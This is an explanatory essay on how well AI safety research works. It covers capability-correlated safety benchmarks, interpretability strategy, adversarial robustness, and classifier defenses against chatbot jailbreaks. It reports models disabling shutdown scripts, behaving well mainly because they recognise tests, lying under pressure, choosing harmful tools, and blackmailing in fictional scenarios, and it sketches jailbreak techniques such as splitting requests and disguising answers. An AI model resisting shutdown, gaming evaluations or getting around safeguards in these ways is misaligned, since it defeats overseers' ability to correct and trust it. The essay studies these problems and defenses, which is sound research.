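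A low capabilities correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues said. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

Correlations can also reverse. The MASK paper, discussed below, notes that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but still larger models later did better. A researcher choosing a topic before that reversal would have concluded that scale made the problem worse. In their 2024 post, adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

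### Results on newer models

The method assumes that one general factor explains most differences between models, and that assumption has held up. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 73 percent across 17 benchmarks, and 68 percent even between benchmarks from different categories. A principal component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* again found one large component, and the second was only borderline significant.

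The largest follow-up supports much of the original claim about safety benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. Some of these correlations were negative, including those for the unsafe behavior group, which contains both WMDP and a sycophancy test, so that group's results don't show the expected improvement in sycophancy. The overall findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

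Desai and colleagues criticized bias testing more strongly than Ren and colleagues, who had thought most bias benchmarks were fairly safe from this problem. Accuracy on BBQ, averaged over its two versions, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

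The exceptions were tests of refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and tests of over-refusal, which check whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Greater capability doesn't remove that trade-off, so a developer who reports only the refusal score can make a model look safer by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

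Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method, such as multiple choice or a language model judge, was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than their subject was. This may explain part of the 2024 results. The 81.2 percent figure for TruthfulQA came from a multiple-choice version, and many ability benchmarks are also multiple-choice. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation for truthfulness alone was 32.8 percent. A model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment, and when the score also counted whether answers were informative, the correlation rose to 72.9 percent.

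Some researchers have followed the advice in *Safetywashing* and built benchmarks that separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false answer, then asked about the same facts in neutral terms to find out what the models believed. It counted an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers, whether or not those were true. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computation used in training was 87.3 percent for accuracy and −59.9 percent for honesty. This shows that larger models can be more accurate without being more honest, though it isn't an independent check on *Safetywashing*, because several people worked on both papers. MASK is now one of six tests in a risk ranking of leading models described in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini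 and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

A different group, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), reached a compatible result about harmful actions in *PropensityBench*. They gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, made the safe one return errors, and added pressures such as a deadline. General capability had little connection with how often a model chose the harmful tool. The tool's name had a large effect. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8 percent of the time when their names sounded dangerous and 59.3 percent when they sounded harmless, although the warnings about the consequences were the same.

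For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, how closely safety scores track capability depends heavily on which score and which models are used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 71 percent with MMLU. The share of safe records that the model recognized as safe had a correlation of only 16 percent across 20 models, down from 85 percent across the first nine tested. The benchmark's official score was even worse, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

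Another correlation shrank when more models were tested. In fictional situations where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 percent across 21 models. Across 40 models the correlation was −16 percent, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations, such as those for bias and jailbreaks, deserve less confidence than the ones around 80 percent.

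Wang and colleagues also compared models by developer. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them, and within a single company the link between capability and safety was weak on average. The study can't identify the cause, but one would expect this pattern if developers' training decisions affect safety separately from capability.

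## Two cases for the research: later benefits and practical use

Some defenders of safety research think its critics are too impatient. They argue that the benefits of basic research come late and in ways nobody can predict, so the lack of a benefit today proves little. Other defenders accept much of the criticism but think researchers can avoid such failures by testing their work against real uses at every step. Interpretability researchers debated this publicly in December 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and urged others to take up more practical work.

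### Benefits that nobody can name beforehand

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo made the case for basic research in a comment on a post by a Google DeepMind team, which wanted researchers to start with a theory of impact and aim for results within about ten years. Ngo thought this approach steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he wrote that researchers can almost never work out a theory of impact for a major breakthrough in advance. Neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world, especially before he had developed it. Ngo asked readers to imagine the two considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

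Ngo also distinguished science from engineering. An engineer may adjust a model until it behaves better without knowing why the adjustment works, which Ngo saw as relying on luck. A scientific approach might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it worked, researchers would know that in advance. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering in Ngo's sense, which includes much of what most people call science.

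In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) recalled that people had once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He added that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, was deeply unfashionable until 2022. His older examples were theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, and information theory before digital communication. Given these reversals, he preferred to judge research claim by claim and was wary of dismissing a whole field.

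These examples are all successes, so they leave out the fields that were never vindicated. Of the 101 promising medical discoveries described earlier, only one was in wide use some 20 years later. The atomic bomb is also an odd example of a benefit. One of Ngo's critics raised a similar worry about AI, arguing that curiosity drove most of its progress until recently and so helped create the danger that safety researchers now want to reduce. Ngo replied that the field paused its effort to understand cognition when deep learning arose, and pursued measurable scores instead. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

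Potts also argued that interpretability had already produced practical benefits. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of interpreting an image classifier to design a better one. But this was a gain in capability, which a program justified by safety can count only as a by-product. Potts acknowledged that he had no success story for safety. He described how OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's internals did not contribute. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on hostile testing of its behavior in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

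David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered Google DeepMind's post with the story of Galileo's telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In his telling, Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification in 1609 and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away. They saw its military use and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The corrected story gives less support to undirected research, because Galileo knew what question he hoped to answer, even if he could not have known what use the answer would be.

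Bau wants to learn what thinking is, whether or not the answer is useful. That is a good reason to do science, but it does not support a claim that the science will reduce harm.

### Telling slow progress from failure

If a research program can always be defended by saying that its benefits may come later, the defense can excuse any failure. Suppose a funder backs 50 curiosity-driven projects, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a major breakthrough. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so the funder may well get nothing despite having chosen sensibly. Now suppose the funder was initially unsure whether the projects had these 2 percent chances or no chance, and considered the two equally likely. After 50 failures, the probability that the projects were worth backing should fall only from 50 percent to about 27 percent. Waiting for breakthroughs is therefore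 a slow way to learn whether a program is any good. Researchers can learn faster from smaller signs of progress, provided that a worthless program would seldom produce them.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, proposed some signs of progress toward the ambitious goal that Google DeepMind had abandoned. One is a reduction in the size of circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behavior. Researchers check a circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values and seeing whether the behavior survives. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares a circuit from 2022 with recent ones from Gao's team. The older circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. The recent circuits needed only about half a dozen channels and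 neurons for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work because Gao's team trained new models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

Gao also conceded that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. He suggested a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's early language model, as a further milestone. Outsiders could tell whether anyone had reached it, but he gave no date by which it should be reached.

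Even if researchers reach these milestones, they will have measured understanding, not safety. Gao argues that the two are connected because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. A commenter doubted that complete understanding was possible, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might overturn the explanation.

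### Building the simple solution first

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, defended his work very differently. His method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm.

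He built it anyway because, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. Warnings that RLHF would fail on some speculative problem did not convince them because nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. A working version would remove the doubts about practicality and let researchers study the serious failures in a real system. It would also help them set priorities, since much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback.

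More ambitious methods could also reuse the parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and a developer again has to train a model on a limited number of human judgments. Christiano thought that most fields advanced by solving real problems one at a time, and that engineers learned which complicated plans were feasible by building them in small steps.

This kind of work can also be slow. Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but his team did not complete its first such project until 2019. He also did not think that every improvement to RLHF counted as alignment research. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure, which is close to asking for a theory of impact.

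### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

Google DeepMind's team turned a similar outlook into a procedure. For a focused project it goes like this:

1. Choose a goal that would help prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The goal might be to detect deception in future models.
2. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Researchers should ask whether success on it would really convince them that they had made progress toward the goal.
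3. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Develop something more complicated only if these fail.

A poor proxy task can mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on an easy benchmark and miss every lie that a model planned more carefully. The team therefore advised researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal.

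The procedure allows for exploratory projects, in which researchers start with a type of model or behavior that is likely to matter, follow their curiosity for a fixed period, and then look for a task that confirms what they found. The team aims for two weeks and allows an extension, but recommends against a second one.

The third step worked well when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not go on to examine its internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade found that some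 of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

### A worked example: a model that recognized its tests

The team's main example came from another company, Anthropic, whose *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives the details. The goal was to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. As a proxy task, Anthropic used 100 invented situations that tempted the model to do wrong, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 percent it said the situation looked like a test.

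The researchers then tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded its activity at the end of each, and subtracted the second record from the first. The result, v, is a list of numbers that points roughly from "real" toward "fictional". During the test they changed the model's activity h to

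h′ = h − c·v

at every word or piece of a word, which should make the situation seem more real to the model. If the strength c is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted it by hand.

Four directions made from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoders all made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 percent of the situations. Ten randomly chosen autoencoder directions produced no misbehavior, so disturbing the model's activations probably doesn't explain the misbehavior by itself.

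Google DeepMind concluded that the original tests measured the model's ability to recognize tests rather than its alignment. Anthropic's results support the weaker conclusion that recognizing tests explained part of the good behavior. Steering produced no misbehavior in scenarios about financial crime. Even in the main test, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11 percent of the time. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that steering had weakened something related to ethics along with the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

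In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of course, Nanda stressed that subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another had succeeded where years of ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing. This is fair for the main test, but in Anthropic's longer simulated audits, one autoencoder direction was also among the most effective.

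The example is less favorable to the procedure. According to Google DeepMind, the project began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. They had no target for the rate of misbehavior, and a target would have spoiled the experiment by encouraging them to pick whichever directions made the model look worst. But their curiosity soon produced useful results, and unlike Newton's or Darwin's, it began with a problem in a model that the company was about to release.

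### What practical tests may miss

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argued that interpretability research is judged both by how well it helps us understand a model and by how much it improves a chosen result, and that the second standard tends to crowd out the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet a project survives only if it beats methods that don't require it. Researchers may then keep whatever improves the result and stop asking what they have learned about the model.

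Google DeepMind had already argued that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to find it. As another compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its internal activity and to express what it has learned in concepts that people can inspect. These tasks reduce the conflict between the measures of success but don't remove it. Google DeepMind acknowledged that some solutions in the hidden-goal experiment amounted to a clever search through the training documents, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

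Dangers that do not show up in current systems are a harder problem for the practical approach. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognize when they were being tested, but hardly anyone observed it before 2025. Someone who insisted on a measurable task in a current model would have had almost nothing to work on until then. When no good proxy task is available, the Google DeepMind team usually recommends waiting. Its companion post gave the example of models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team expected the field to move to such models eventually, which would stop people from monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. But the team couldn't tell which existing models of this kind resembled the future ones. If the change happens quickly, researchers who waited may have little time to respond.

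The problems current systems show are often ones customers complain about, so practical research may drift toward whatever is profitable. Critics of RLHF made this charge, arguing that it helped companies sell chatbots and so hastened more dangerous systems, though Christiano thought the effect was small. The Google DeepMind team denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and pointed out that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. This is evidence about the team's motives, but a company can still reward profitable safety work more than other safety work.

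### Where the two defenses disagree

The two sides disagree less than the examples of Newton and Darwin suggest. The Google DeepMind team accepted that the most important discoveries might come from undirected work, and wanted part of the field to keep doing it. But they thought too many researchers already preferred such work because they enjoyed it, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably pick a practical one. Nanda's own hopes had changed in the same direction. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

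Whether anyone can write a theory of impact in advance is partly an empirical question. The 2016 list of safety problems is the best test, because it predates the results. Interpretability is a second test, because Nanda wrote down 19 theories of impact in 2022 and critics can check them individually, as *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* does. Ngo's view would gain support if the field's main benefits turned out to be ones nobody had listed.

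The two sides also disagree about how closely current systems resemble later ones. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply. Google DeepMind's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. The problem in the worked example has carried over to at least one later model. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Methods may carry over less well. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that researchers can extract secrets from current models by forcing an answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is", and expected more capable models to see through the trick.

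Research on small image changes and certified defenses is relevant to this question because researchers began with small classifiers and hoped their results would extend to larger systems. RLHF is also relevant because researchers first tried it on simulated robots and video games and later used it to train chatbots.

Google DeepMind's team wants research to produce results within about ten years and especially values work that could do so in two to five, in case AGI arrives by then. Ngo set no time limit. Researchers have worked on robustness to small image changes for thirteen years and on certified defenses for nine, so even a patient judge can ask what this work has produced. Sparse autoencoders have had about three years. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them and had already lowered their priority by the time of its December 2025 post, but a believer in basic research would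 say it is still far too early to tell.

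## Did robustness to small image changes help protect deployed systems?

Research on small image changes began with modest aims. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues mainly reported a weakness, and suggested that training on adversarial examples might improve networks' accuracy in general. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues described knowledge of the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it". By 2017 the aim was security. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed to the use of classifiers in self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and concluded from its experiments that "secure neural networks are within reach".

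In this theory of impact, researchers would learn to train networks that no small change to an image could fool, and engineers would then use them in products that people attack. Mądry and colleagues knew that small changes were not the only danger, and called robustness to them a stepping stone toward fully resistant networks.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes that nobody can see have such large effects. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 inputs. Suppose the classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the products. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255 of the range from black to white.

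The best attack raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Each input contributes only about 0.0003 to this shift. If the classifier labels a picture "cat" whenever the score is above zero, the attack can turn a fairly confident "cat" score of 0.9 into "not a cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. This is why a network can classify very noisy images correctly and still fail when an attacker calculates the changes.

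Designers build real networks largely from parts that behave like weighted sums, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks vulnerable in the same way as a simple weighted sum.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst the rules allow. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

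min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and S for the set of allowed changes. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so researchers use gradients to approximate both. The numbers below come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

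1. Take a batch of training images and shift every input by a random amount of at most 8/255.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each input, and move the input by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes it more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
3. Repeat the second step until the inputs have moved ten times.
4. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered images falls.
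5. Go on to the next batch, and calculate new changes against the updated network.

The attack has to be recalculated each time because the network changes as it learns. These calculations make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The idea clearly works to some extent. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single-step version that needs less compute, and it cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 percent.

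The weak point is finding the maximum. If the search in steps 2 and 3 misses the worst change, the network may learn to resist the search but not a better attacker. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended with similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack based on slopes would do much better. Their best network got 89 percent of attacked digits right. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, the figure was only 46 percent, even though the paper claimed that security was within reach.

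### Defenses that failed under better attacks

Other researchers proposed many alternatives, but most didn't work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at one leading conference that year. They included only defenses that lacked mathematical proofs and were said to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the slopes useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

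For example, such a defense might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows slopes can't tell which way to change the picture. But the rounded picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can round as usual when computing the network's answer and ignore the rounding when computing the slope. The resulting slope is slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial examples, because the defense made the network's errors harder to find but didn't remove them.

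The two defenses that didn't rely on this were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 47 percent of attacked photographs correctly, about the accuracy they had reported.

Some of the researchers who broke defenses and some who built them then wrote a joint guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They told researchers to state a threat model, to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and above all to test each defense with attacks designed against it, which is called adaptive evaluation. Existing attacks had been tuned to earlier defenses, so withstanding them was little evidence that a new defense worked.

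Researchers took up the advice to test defenses with adaptive attacks, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defenses tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke them all using only well-known techniques. The sample wasn't random, because they chose the defenses for variety, but they reported every defense they first selected. Across the 2018 and 2020 studies, 20 of 22 defenses failed at least partly.

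Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, was concerned that defenses were failing in the same way as before. He worried most that researchers had argued at length that their defenses did more than confuse the attacker's search, and had been wrong. He blamed both the difficulty of testing defenses well and the incentives. Each leading conference received 50 to 100 papers on defenses, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them, and a researcher who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

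Carlini also complained that reviewers wanted defenses that worked under every threat model and that they rejected good papers with narrower aims. He would rather have seen researchers do "something incremental, well".

### Slow progress on one benchmark

Adversarial training did improve, and a shared test measured by how much. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every network. An earlier study using these attacks had found that almost all published defenses were weaker than their inventors reported. When someone finds a stronger attack on a particular network, the leaderboard records a lower score for it.

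These are some of the results on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. The attacker may change each input by up to 8/255.

| Network | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best network from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), the leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |

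The score rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four. The leading network was already two years old, and it still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked images on a task with only ten categories.

Robust networks now lose less ordinary accuracy than early ones did. This matters because an attacker who can submit any picture, the case that Gilmer and his co-authors stressed, can keep submitting pictures until the network makes an ordinary mistake. That would take about eight tries on average against the 2017 network and sixteen against the leader. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, found that the newest robust networks were closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones, but that the gap was still substantial, especially on harder collections of images.

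Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power would be enough to match human performance. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial images and fitted curves to the results, which level off at about 90 percent. Reaching human performance this way would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer. The forecast is uncertain because it goes so far beyond the data, and a better training method could make it irrelevant, but it gives no reason to expect that scaling up the present method will be enough.

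They then showed people the pictures that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimated that people, too, would get only about 90 percent of attacked pictures right, because the attack had changed the content of roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fit. For example, one picture labeled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people.

The leader's 73.71 percent is therefore better than it looks, since the best possible score is probably nearer 90 than 100. The limit of 8/255 was supposed to allow only changes that leave the content alone, but here it allows some that alter what people see. Norm bounds also rule out some changes that people would hardly notice, as the earlier example of the shifted digit showed.

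### Side benefits

The first by-product was the better accuracy on ordinary digits that Goodfellow and colleagues reported. The gain was small, with error falling from 0.94 to 0.84 percent and averaging 0.78 percent in a larger network. The benefit didn't carry over to the stronger training that later researchers used on photographs. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, even the best defended network in the table is slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures than the undefended one.

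A more lasting by-product is that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their network's weights had become more localized and easier to understand. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites several later papers which found that the gradients of such networks, and the changes that fool them, better match what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues' pictures are an extreme example because they also fooled people. These findings are useful to people who study machine or animal vision, but they don't protect deployed systems.

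Attacks are also a good way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues' guide gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

There is much less to report about direct use. The clearest case of research on calculated attacks changing a product is Google's more robust file-type model for Gmail. Carlini wrote one of the field's standard papers on attacks, which became the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), he called citations a terrible measure of impact. He wrote that methods for breaking ciphers had changed computer security, but that after his own paper "the fundamental way we build and use computers isn't any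 different". He also thought that someone else would have done the work just as well if he hadn't.

### Safeguards for chatbots

The best hope for a larger benefit is in chatbots. Companies train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with jailbreaks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a defense against jailbreaks that has held up much better than most defenses against small image changes.

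*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an attacker who has no expert training and wants a chatbot's help making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a trick that works once is of limited use. The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field.

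To stop such strategies, the team trained separate classifiers to watch the conversation:

1. People write a list of rules, called a constitution, that says which subjects are allowed and which are not. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes many questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and rephrase them, or disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks.
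3. A language model invents further attacks, which go into the training data too.
4. One classifier learns to judge the user's messages. Another judges the chatbot's answer while the chatbot is writing it, and can cut it off partway.

The team offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype guarded chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending over 3,000 hours in total. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary requests, too many for a product.

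An improved version was practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded chatbot for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, no one passed all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least the first level spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

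The public test was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have changed them in response to the attacks.

Further attacks on the first system led to its 2026 successor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could hide a request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or have the chatbot disguise its answer. A disguised answer may look harmless alone but not next to the question, so the new classifier reads both together. To save money, a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activity first checks every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional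 Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing required.

Testers attacked this system for over 1,700 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal, far below the 2025 figure of 0.38 points. Most of that improvement came before the new design, since Anthropic's latest version of the older system already refused 0.073 percent.

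The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four serious weaknesses. They exposed one, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

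Independent tests suggest the same. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer system. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and protection varied greatly between companies and between kinds of request. It didn't name the two systems or say which safeguards made the difference, so we can't attribute the increase to any one method.

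Expert effort is a reasonable stand-in for harm if most would-be attackers have little skill or patience. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which a weapon takes many steps and the attacker needs help with each. If there are ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60 percent chance of getting a usable answer at each, the attacker gets through all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. The attacker's real odds could be much better, because someone who fails at one step can try again or look elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many attacks the classifiers have prevented.

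### What chatbot defenses owe to research on images

The new defenses follow much of the advice from the failures with images. Sharma and colleagues stated a threat model before they built anything. They told the people attacking the system how it was designed, and their automated tests included attacks designed to get past classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide when they warn that attackers usually find ways around defenses that once worked. Training on newly invented attacks also resembles adversarial training, although a language model now writes the attacks and no formula identifies the worst one.

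Chatbot inputs have no norm bound, because a user can send any text. The standard of success also differs. An image defense fails on a picture if any allowed change fools it. By that standard the 2025 prototype was broken, since in more than 30 reports it gave a substantial answer to the easiest of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues accepted such failures because one answer gives an untrained attacker little help. Their aim was narrower than perfect robustness and more closely tied to harm, much like the restricted defenses Carlini had wanted conferences to accept.

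*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak image defenses and found the combination little better than its parts against an adaptive attacker. This seems to conflict with the newer work on Anthropic's system, where the probe and the larger classifier did better together than either did alone. A likely reason is that researchers who attack image defenses usually have the whole network and can compute its gradients, while a user of a commercial chatbot sees little more than answers and refusals. If so, the old result may still apply to models that anyone can download.

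All this may owe very little to research on images. Sharma and colleagues compare their method only with other ways of protecting language models. They draw on content moderation and earlier attacks against language models, and borrow the idea of layered protection from the study of industrial accidents. Threat models are standard in computer security, and the rule that a defense must survive an attacker who knows how it works goes back to an 1883 paper on military ciphers. The team first tried the closest equivalent to adversarial training, which was to train the chatbot itself on successful attacks. They found that the benefits didn't reliably extend to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they built separate classifiers.

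Some evidence suggests that research on image attacks did help. Anthropic's 2025 post traces jailbreaks back to attacks described more than ten years earlier, and Javier Rando and Dan Hendrycks, who have both studied adversarial attacks, commented on the paper before it appeared. More importantly, hardly any machine learning researchers in 2017 tested their defenses as security engineers do, by designing attacks against them. They learned to do so because others kept breaking their image defenses, and the practice was familiar by the time chatbots needed protection.

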